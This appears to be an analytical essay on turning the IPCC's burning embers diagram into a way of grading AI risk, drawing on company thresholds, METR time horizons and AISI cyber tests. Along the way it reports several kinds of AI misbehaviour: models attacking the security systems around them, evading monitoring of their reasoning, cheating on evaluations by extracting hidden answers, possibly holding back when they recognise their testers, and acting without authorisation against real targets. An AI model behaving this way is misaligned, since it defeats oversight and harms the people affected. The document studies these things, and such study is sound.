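Anthropic has had to keep rewriting this definition. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It admits the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". IPCC authors also changed their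 definitions, but their revisions were years apart rather than months.

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR examined the unredacted version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

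On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the safety document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety document concerns a single model while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

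The difference between 1.97 and 2 barely changes the level of danger, but a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. On an ember, the same evidence would leave the colour near the end of a blend between two colours, with a confidence level attached. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report it has heavily redacted. It also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

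Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic reserves the right to pause in any circumstances, so the timing alone does not show that the threshold caused the pause.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

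OpenAI has taken a model all the way through its scale. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI had rated its strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor the model's reasoning and actions whenever it could act on its own, including during training.

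As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On these, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin with far less output, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control through a hardened browser when the browser opened a file. It also found a route from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

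On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The definition requires "many" systems, but OpenAI's published examples cover only one browser and one operating system. The conclusion therefore required a judgement about how far the examples generalise, just as IPCC experts judge how far a few crop studies represent world farming. OpenAI gave no confidence level, although its change in wording from "cannot rule out" in August to "we now believe" in September informally serves as one.

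Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. It had judged that safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra tried it in none.

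Monitoring Astra's written reasoning had become a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI also found that it broke safety restrictions less often overall, so the net effect on risk is hard to judge.

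"Critical" describes what the model can do, not how much danger remains once safeguards are in place. The sea-level embers show the risk to the same place twice, once with little response and once with the maximum response. OpenAI instead gives one grade for capability and then a separate verdict that the model is safe enough to release. Critical is also OpenAI's highest level, so a much more capable successor would get the same rating, just as purple is the highest level on an ember.

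### What experts think of thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford asked specialists between August and October 2024 how thresholds should work. They invited 268 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of the 379 invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

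Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. Most thought a company should disclose publicly when a model exceeds a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do. They were also divided on how to justify a particular threshold and how many tiers there should be. The number of colours on an AI version of the bar is therefore unsettled, as it once was for the IPCC.

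Many of their worries were about companies measuring their own risks. Companies have conflicts of interest and may underestimate risks, "whether intentionally or unintentionally", to stay below a risk threshold. Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, so outsiders would struggle to show that a company had underestimated its risks.

The events of 2026 only partly support this concern. According to Zinner, METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic and OpenAI both later declared that they had reached a threshold, and OpenAI still released its model. A company that can decide for itself what to do after crossing a threshold has less reason to hide the crossing, but the threshold is also less useful for restraining it.

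Schuett and colleagues caution that participants were never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool at all, which may have implied that they are. Some participants raised doubts anyway. The survey was also done before any company had announced a threshold crossing like Astra's.

### Colours, tiers and probabilities

The scheme that looks most like the embers is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. It has two lines for each risk, a yellow line for early warning signs and a red line for what the two organizations consider intolerable. In the green zone, below both lines, developers can release a model routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone they should add protections and control its release. In the red zone they should suspend development, deployment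 or both.

The laboratory then tested that year's leading models in seven areas. None crossed a red line. All were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, while most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation. Most were green for self-replication and strategic deception, though some reasoning models were yellow. The testers could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical risks. Newer models have made these ratings obsolete, but the layout is useful because readers can quickly see which areas are riskier for a given model.

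Unlike the embers, the zones attach an instruction to each colour, something the IPCC has always avoided. They also keep the green that the 2001 embers team replaced with white.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, grades only the danger of people losing control of an AI system. It ranks cases by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Purple on an ember is based on similar criteria. But the tiers classify outcomes and do not show how capable a model must be before each outcome becomes a serious risk.

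*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) applies another method, one that engineers use in the nuclear and aerospace industries. Analysts trace the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate the likelihood and severity along the way. Suppose an accident needs three failures, with chances of 10%, 20% and 5% given the ones before. The overall chance is 0.1%. If the true chance of each failure is three times the estimate, the overall chance is 2.7%, or 27 times as high. Nuclear engineers can check many of their numbers against records of failed pumps and valves, but AI has few such records for its worst outcomes.

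Anthropic grades AI risk in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four narrower claims, each of which it rates only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together these could make a strong case if they were independent, but they all concern the same family of models and come from the same company, so a flaw in one could easily affect the others. Still, because the report separates the claims, readers can see where they disagree.

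### What a shared figure would need

All of these schemes have named levels, and all depend on expert judgement, as the embers do. They differ from the embers in what surrounds the levels:

| Feature | Burning embers | Company frameworks | Shanghai zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis | Global warming, the same for every risk | None; each threshold describes a different ability | None; each area has its own tests |
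| Confidence | Rated for each transition | Stated in words, if at all | Stated in words for some areas |
| Risks side by side | Yes | Listed, but rated separately by each company | Yes |
| Who judges | Experts from many countries | Mostly the developer | The laboratory that ran the tests |

The most important thing missing from AI risk grading is a common axis like warming. The IPCC can say that one risk becomes high at 1.2°C and another at 2°C. A developer can say that a model has reached a cyber threshold and not a biological one, but can't show how far apart those thresholds are. Confidence ratings would be easier to add, since the experts who write these assessments already express doubt in words.

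Two international bodies could publish a shared figure. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 governments recognised a need to manage the risks of advanced AI together. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Like the IPCC's reports, it reviews published research and does not recommend policies. It describes risks and gaps in the evidence in prose, with no set scale of risk levels.

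The first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, records that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. An ember would probably turn these three positions, which prose can keep separate, into one long blend.

The other body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that, like IPCC reports, is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, voted against the panel's membership in February 2026.

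Either body would have to rely on AI companies for much of the evidence about their models, whereas the IPCC could base the embers mostly on studies that climate researchers had published. METR could question Anthropic's figures only because Anthropic had shared the private version, and Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published.

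## What a burning embers diagram for AI would look like

Nobody appears to have published a burning embers diagram for AI. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023), a paper by researchers at Cambridge and Oxford, may come closest, with a figure that sketches a simplified landscape of future AI systems and their risks. The diagram described below is hypothetical. Its colour changes are invented to show how such a figure would work and where it would fail, and they do not indicate how dangerous any real model is.

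### Choosing the bars

The bars could show cyberattack, biological misuse, loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power and harm to work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, covers all five and others, such as autonomous weapons and the slow loss of human skills, so somebody would have to cut the list down. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by a large team, examines which AI risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable and who is most responsible. Answers to those questions would be a sensible place to start.

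The five candidates are less alike than the IPCC's reasons for concern. People commit cyberattacks with AI, whereas loss of control comes from the systems themselves, and harm to work is a change in the economy that nobody need intend. They also grow with different things:

| Candidate ember | What the harm would be | How well skill at long software tasks tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Theft, disruption, damage to infrastructure | Fairly well, since hacking is mostly software work |
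| Biological misuse | Deaths from a pathogen that someone releases deliberately | Poorly, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill |
| Loss of control | Systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them | In part, since it also depends on what the systems aim at |
| Concentration of power | A few people gain control that others cannot check | In part, since it also depends on who owns the best models |
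| Harm to work | Lost jobs and lower wages | In part, since it also depends on how fast employers adopt AI |

The bar for loss of control may need splitting. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. A bar whose colors blend into each other suits the gradual kind but would misrepresent the sudden kind.

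### Choosing the axis

The best-known candidate for the vertical axis is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. A model with a 4-hour horizon might complete about 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

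The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks. Because the horizon grows by multiplication, an AI ember would need an axis on which each equal step doubles it, from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no such axis can do what temperature does. He points out that going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 2°C to 3°C, while measures of AI show which model is better but not by how much. If hours on METR's scale were equal units of ability, the gain from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be larger than the gain from no ability at all to Opus 4.5, which nobody believes. Counting doublings gives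 a more sensible answer, but Lewis argues that nothing in the data shows that doublings are the true units either.

This objection is serious for only some uses of an ember. To place a colour change, experts need only an axis that puts models in the right order. They can decide that the risk becomes high somewhere between a 4-hour model and a 32-hour model without claiming that the steps between are equal. But they can't make claims that depend on the shape of the curve. Marbaix and colleagues could say that risk rises by one level per degree of warming, but a similar statement about AI would change if someone redrew the axis in hours instead of doublings.

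The order can also fail when one model is better at code and another at biology. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) starts from the same premise. The problem is smaller for cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. The experts would probably have to give the ember for biological misuse its own axis, as the IPCC did when it drew coastal risks against sea level, but they would then lose the side-by-side comparison that makes the climate figure useful.

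### Writing the levels

The IPCC's four levels carry over with few changes:

| Colour | Risk level | Possible criterion for cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | Investigators cannot trace any harm to the abilities of AI models |
| Yellow | Moderate | Investigators can trace real harm to them, with at least medium confidence |
| Red | High | Severe and widespread harm, above a stated sum of money or number of people, that victims can still repair |
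| Purple | Very high | Severe harm that is largely irreversible or keeps recurring, against which defenders have little they can do |

Without a stated sum, each expert would decide separately what "severe" means. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* has a finer scale that the diagram could borrow from, with six levels of harm from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". Its worked examples include losses equivalent to $500 billion.

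White has the same weakness in an AI diagram as in the climate one. An attacker who uses AI well may leave no evidence of it, so the bar could stay white for some time after the harm began.

### A worked ember for cyberattack

The table gives invented transitions on METR's scale for two bars, one for weak safeguards and one for strong. This follows the IPCC's practice of drawing one bar for little adaptation and another for a lot. With weak safeguards, anyone can use a model's full abilities. With strong safeguards, the developer controls access, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and watches for misuse.

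| Transition (all figures invented) | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| White to yellow | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours |
| Yellow to red | 4 to 32 hours | 16 to 128 hours |
| Red to purple | 64 to 512 hours | 256 to 2,048 hours |

If the colour shifts evenly with each doubling, a dashed line at 27 hours, for the best public models of November 2026, would cross the left-hand bar about nine tenths of the way from yellow to red and the right-hand bar a quarter of the way. This invented example assumes that strong safeguards offset two doublings.

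Real experts would have trouble choosing that number. AISI lists monitoring use, filtering requests, banning users and withdrawing the model as steps a developer can take while it keeps a model on its own servers. OpenAI adds a stricter refusal policy for accounts that it considers higher risk. But a refusal rate does not translate directly into safety. If Astra let 8.5% of disallowed cyber requests through and attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which let 41% through, the chance would be over 99%. Attempts are not really independent, and monitoring is partly meant to catch people who keep trying, so these figures are rough upper guesses for a persistent attacker whom nobody stops.

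The two bars also describe models that exist at the same time. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and AISI notes that users can strip out many of their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers got round this by asking again.

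At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a lag of four to seven months is between one and two doublings. If the best closed model is at 27 hours, the best open one would be at roughly 7 to 12 hours, which is a quarter to a little over half of the way to red on the weak-safeguards bar. So the open model, though less able, would carry at least as much risk as the closed one behind strong safeguards. This calculation applies a lag measured on AISI's cyber tests to METR's scale, and AISI warns that the lag may not hold for the biggest recent jumps. Still, it suggests that publishing only the right-hand bar would show the risk from one company's product and leave out the risk from open models.

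### How fast the colours would change

The weak-safeguards bar blends from yellow to red between 4 and 32 hours, which is three doublings. Kinniment and colleagues estimate the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the change would take about 11 months at that rate. The IPCC's ember for extreme weather goes from yellow to red over 0.5°C of warming. At the measured rate of 0.27°C per decade, that takes about 18.5 years, or about 20 times as long.

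Estimates of the doubling time have changed. METR's first, for 2019 to early 2025, was seven months. METR (2026) then changed its pool of tasks, and that alone reduced its estimate for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89. AISI measures a separate time horizon for cyber tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its doubling-time estimate from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, and that newer models were faster still.

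| Estimate | Doubling time | Time from 4 to 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 24 months |
| METR, software tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 21 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 14 months |
| METR, software tasks since 2024, new task pool | 89 days | 9 months |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 11 months |

Even the slowest of these crosses the blend in two years.

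Because AI capabilities grow so quickly, a misplaced colour on the diagram would cause a smaller error in time than it does for climate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every check, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings were systematically wrong. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months, whereas an error of 0.1°C in the warming record corresponds to almost four years. Experts could therefore be imprecise about where an AI risk turns red and still give governments a usable date, though with little notice.

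Warming also differs from capability in who moves it. The world has a single average temperature, which responds slowly to what billions of people do. Capability depends on a few companies, and the reading on the axis jumps on the day one of them releases a model. It may also push itself along. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the roughly twofold speed-up (plausible range 1.3 to 3) that METR found at Anthropic. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

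Unlike warming, more capable AI also gives people better tools to defend themselves. A company can use it to find and fix its own security flaws, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already encourages firms to use AI for defence. If defenders gained more from AI than attackers did, the bar for cyber risk could in principle turn from red back to yellow higher up the axis. No climate ember has ever done that, and whether a cyber ember would is one of the things experts would disagree about most.

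### Whether the risk is graded or switches on

A blended bar assumes that risk rises gradually. METR's trend supports this, and so did AISI's early tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a fixed compute budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for an August 2024 model to 9.8 for a February 2026 model. The best single run reached step 22.

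Then, in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack. AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successors succeeded in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Only about ten weeks passed between METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

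The test has limits. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Eleven successes out of eleven are also compatible with a true success rate of about 76%. Even with these limits, the result shows a steep rise.

A smooth gain in ability can still produce it. Suppose that an attack takes 100 steps, the model must get every step right, and its chance of error on each step halves every few months. The longest attack that it completes half the time then doubles with each halving, just as METR's horizon does:

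| Chance of error per step | Longest attack with even odds | Success on a 100-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 steps | 2% |
| 2% | 34 steps | 13% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 61% |
| 0.25% | 277 steps | 78% |

The middle column grows steadily while the right-hand column rises much faster. But going from 2% to 78% takes four doublings, which is more than a year at METR's rate, so the rise is steep but not sudden.

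The model's success rate rises much more steeply if it can retry failed steps. Suppose it gets ten attempts at each of 100 steps. If each attempt works 30% of the time, the model gets through a given step 97.2% of the time and finishes all 100 in 6% of runs. If each attempt works 40% of the time, it finishes in 55% of runs, and at 50% it finishes in 91%. An improvement that looks modest on any single step takes the model from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. This is probably close to what happens in practice, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes.

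Alternatively, GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked a skill that the range required. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. If one step requires original research, a model that can't do it will always fail, however reliable it is on the other steps. The published results fit both explanations.

METR's data suggest how to reconcile the trend with the jump. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the smooth curve is largely an average over many tasks, each of which goes from failure to success at a different point. The security company Irregular compared the same two models on a wide range of problems, and the improvement looks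 graded. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on a set of tests with real software and hardware rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, Elite.

So a blended bar represents cybercrime as a whole fairly well, because the world's computers range from unguarded to very well guarded and become vulnerable one after another, but it is poorly suited to a particular disaster, such as an attack on a power grid that requires every step in a long sequence to succeed. Climate scientists keep embers and tipping points separate, and it would be sensible to do the same here, with a blended bar for the total and marks beside it for specific attacks, showing the range of horizons at which experts expect each to become feasible.

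The marks would not capture everything, because an attack keeps getting cheaper after it becomes possible. GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months later, it took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's success rate had already reached its maximum, so it did not reflect this improvement, which makes a considerable difference to how many criminals could afford to try.

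### Tests that saturate, and models that cheat

Unlike a thermometer, tests of AI can run out of scale. By early 2026 METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to test the best models, and it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. On the invented bar, that interval runs from just above plain yellow to past the end of the blend, so readers could not tell from the diagram whether the risk was moderate or high. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

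Harder tests are a partial answer, and METR's November figures come from a new set. But each new set measures slightly differently, as the change from 109 to 89 days showed. AISI also found that letting models use ten times as much computing raised their performance on its ranges by up to 59%, so whoever publishes the axis would have to fix a computing budget and state it.

Cheating is harder to deal with. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had tried on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's measured horizon depended heavily on how it counted such runs. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It also reports that an AI agent in a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures, and a model that knows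 who is testing it could in principle hold back. An ember could show this uncertainty through its confidence levels, but many transitions would have to be marked "low". Experts would have to judge whether each model was more likely to have cheated, which usually inflates its score, or to have held back, which lowers it.

### A short record of harm

The IPCC placed its lower transitions with high or very high confidence because it had decades of observations. Observations of AI cover only a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some risks have already led to documented harms, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

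The gap is uneven, so an AI diagram could rest on firm evidence at the bottom of some bars and on speculation at the bottom of others. Loss of control has at least one usable data point. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why the model responsible, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply-chain attack. That is a detected event with an established cause, which is roughly the standard for yellow. For a pandemic engineered with a model's help, the experts would have only laboratory exercises and threat models to work from. Leaving a blank there would be better than guessing, as it was for purple in the Fifth Assessment.

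### Disagreement too wide for one bar

AI experts disagree about whether some risks exist, while climate experts who disagreed were usually a degree or so apart. Suppose one AI expert places high risk from loss of control at 8 hours on the axis, another places it at 1,000 hours, and a third places it nowhere. Those answers can't be averaged, so no single bar can represent them.

The obvious remedy is to print a row of thin bars, one for each expert's estimate, so readers can see the disagreement. The figure would be ugly, but it would be more informative than a consensus, and the Paris interviews suggest that policymakers would take more notice of it. A single bar might well be possible for cyberattack, where there is something to measure.

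### A gradient that invites delay

AI companies' frameworks set thresholds because crossing one triggers action. A gradual color scale has no such trigger, so a government that sees a bar a third of the way to red can always decide to wait until it is halfway. In the threshold games, too, groups mostly contributed too little when the threshold was uncertain.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. If a government waits a year to act on climate change, the world warms by 0.03°C. At METR's current rate, the AI time horizon grows tenfold in a year, which is more than the whole width of the invented blend. An annual report would miss the transition, and one on the IPCC's cycle of six to eight years would be too slow to be useful. The publisher of an AI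 ember would have to redraw it every few months. The Sixth Assessment's procedure could just about manage that, since each round of estimates took four to six weeks.

A developer can use both thresholds and an embers diagram by marking each threshold on the bar where the colour starts to change, not halfway through the change. The line then marks when to act, and the colours show the risk beyond it. The line's position matters more than it would for climate. In the invented example, a company that waits until the bar is halfway to red has about five months before it is fully red, which is as long as AISI needed to build Zero Energy.
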